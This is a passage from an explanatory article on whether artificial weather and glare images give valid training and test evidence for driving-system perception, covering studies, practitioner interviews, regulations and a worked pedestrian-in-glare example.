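Real bad-weather images gave the best results in fog and snow but the worst in rain, and style transfer had the highest average. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the real images worked best. They trained each version only once, so differences this small could easily be chance. The colour changes, blur and mixing raised the average from 0.485 to 0.504 without extra weather images, which was a larger effect than any kind of added weather had.

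These results don't show that the same images would give accurate test scores, because neither experiment compared a detector's scores on artificial weather with its scores on matching real weather. A test image also has to be about as hard as the real condition, whereas a training image can be too hard, or wrong in many details, and still teach the model to rely on features that remain visible in real fog.

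For example, a detector might miss 10 percent of cars in real fog and 40 percent in exaggerated fog. After training on the exaggerated fog, it might miss 6 percent and 12 percent. The training worked, but the artificial test overstated the failure rate fourfold before training and twofold afterwards, and showed an improvement of 28 percentage points instead of the real 4.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing with kinds of image change the model did not see in training. This prevents a model from scoring well just because it has learned one particular filter, but it doesn't make the new filter any closer to real weather.

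### What companies and researchers accept as evidence

Companies that test driving systems seem to judge a simulation by what it is used to test. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. The interviewees considered a simulation good enough for testing planning or control even if it was unsuitable for testing perception. Two of them said lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour were expensive or difficult to reproduce, and another said it was hard to judge the realism of camera images and LiDAR data.

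None of the nine interviewees described an established way to decide when tests were realistic enough. Song and colleagues recruited seven of them through existing contacts and did not inspect any tests, so the interviews show how some practitioners think but not how common their views are.

Published research often has a real reference for comparison, but not always the one that a claim needs. In their October 2026 mapping of 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded what each study compared its results with:

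| Reference | Studies |
|---|---|
| Real scene, sensor data and vehicle control | 55 |
| Real scene and sensor data, no vehicle control | 49 |
| No reference for any of the three | 40 |
| Everything simulated | 14 |
| Other combinations | 77 |

A recording of real fog can support a claim about detection, but not about closed-loop driving. Fully real references aren't automatically better, since a drive in clear weather provides no evidence about fog.

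Lambertenghi and colleagues also sorted the studies' measurements into four families: sensor data or perception, driving behaviour, vehicle movement, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used at least two families, and three used all four. Even those three may not have traced an image error through the car's behaviour to a changed test result. To show how often image errors change test results, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend pairing simulated tests with physical ones and reporting all four combinations of pass and fail.

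### What the rules ask for

Official guidance also ties a simulation's credibility to its use. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the UN's NATM guidelines for assessing automated driving recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. By that standard, a photorealistic picture of glare would still need to be compared with physical glare, and a comparison made in one kind of glare wouldn't automatically cover others.

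The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, has one annex on physical tests and another on principles for assessing whether a virtual toolchain is credible. A proposal for the draft UN regulation on automated driving, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. These tests could use scenarios outside the operational design domain but should stay within what the toolchain can simulate.

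*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published technical guidance on the credibility of virtual testing.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as glare obscuring a working camera's image. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to turn the aims of this standard and the UN guidelines into measurable criteria, including a limit on how much mismatch is acceptable for a particular claim.

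Some qualification schemes don't cover the images. ISO has separate guidelines for qualifying a whole virtual test environment, but they exclude validating individual sensor models. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, combines checks of the simulation with physical tests, but its virtual-testing protocol allows idealised perception, where the simulator can give the driving software a pedestrian's true position. Such a test can't establish whether the camera would have detected the pedestrian.

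### A pedestrian missed in artificial glare

A detector finds the pedestrian in a photograph of a crossing but misses them after a tester adds a low sun. The edit is unrealistic, since the flare is too big and the shadows point the wrong way. A colleague who hasn't seen the original can still pick out the pedestrian in the edited image.

If a tester pastes a flare into an image and the model then misses a pedestrian who is still visible, the team has found a fault, provided it requires the model to find every pedestrian that a person can see. The team doesn't yet know the cause. To look for it, the tester should move the flare, soften its edges, and replace it with a dull grey patch of the same size. If the model also misses the pedestrian with the patch, the problem is probably the pasted shape and not the brightness.

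A physical test can then show whether real glare has the same effect. The tester parks the car facing a low sun just outside the camera's view, asks a colleague to stand at the crossing, and films with and without a board shading the lens. The scene stays the same, so if the detector misses the colleague only when the lens is unshaded, glare is the likely cause. If the sun is inside the picture, a board would hide part of the scene, so a strong lamp that the tester can switch on and off would imitate it better.

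The tester also needs video to find out how much the miss matters. At 50 kilometres an hour and 30 frames a second, a car travels 46 centimetres between frames. Missing a pedestrian for one frame may be harmless, but if the model misses them for two seconds, the car travels 28 metres without detecting them.

If the concern is an attacker who dazzles the camera, the tester has to show that a lamp someone could realistically carry or install produces the effect from the relevant distance. How often glare from a low sun occurs doesn't matter in this case.

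Ranking two models takes more than one missed pedestrian. Suppose that on 500 images with the same artificial glare, model A misses 15 pedestrians that B finds, and B misses 5 that A finds. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4 percent of the time, so A is probably worse in this artificial glare. The tester should repeat the comparison with glare that saturates the pixels, in case the first kind of glare happens to favour B. A few hundred real photographs taken towards a low sun would then show whether A is also worse in real glare.

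The single image does not show how often the model will miss pedestrians in use. To estimate that, the tester needs driving records that show how often cars meet pedestrians in strong glare, and a sample of those encounters to run the model on. If the model misses 24 pedestrians in 200 separate encounters, its failure rate in real glare is 12 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 8 to 17. If 1 percent of all encounters with pedestrians involve such glare, these misses add about 0.12 percentage points to the overall rate of missed pedestrians. Using a 30 percent failure rate from an artificial test would have given 0.3 points instead.
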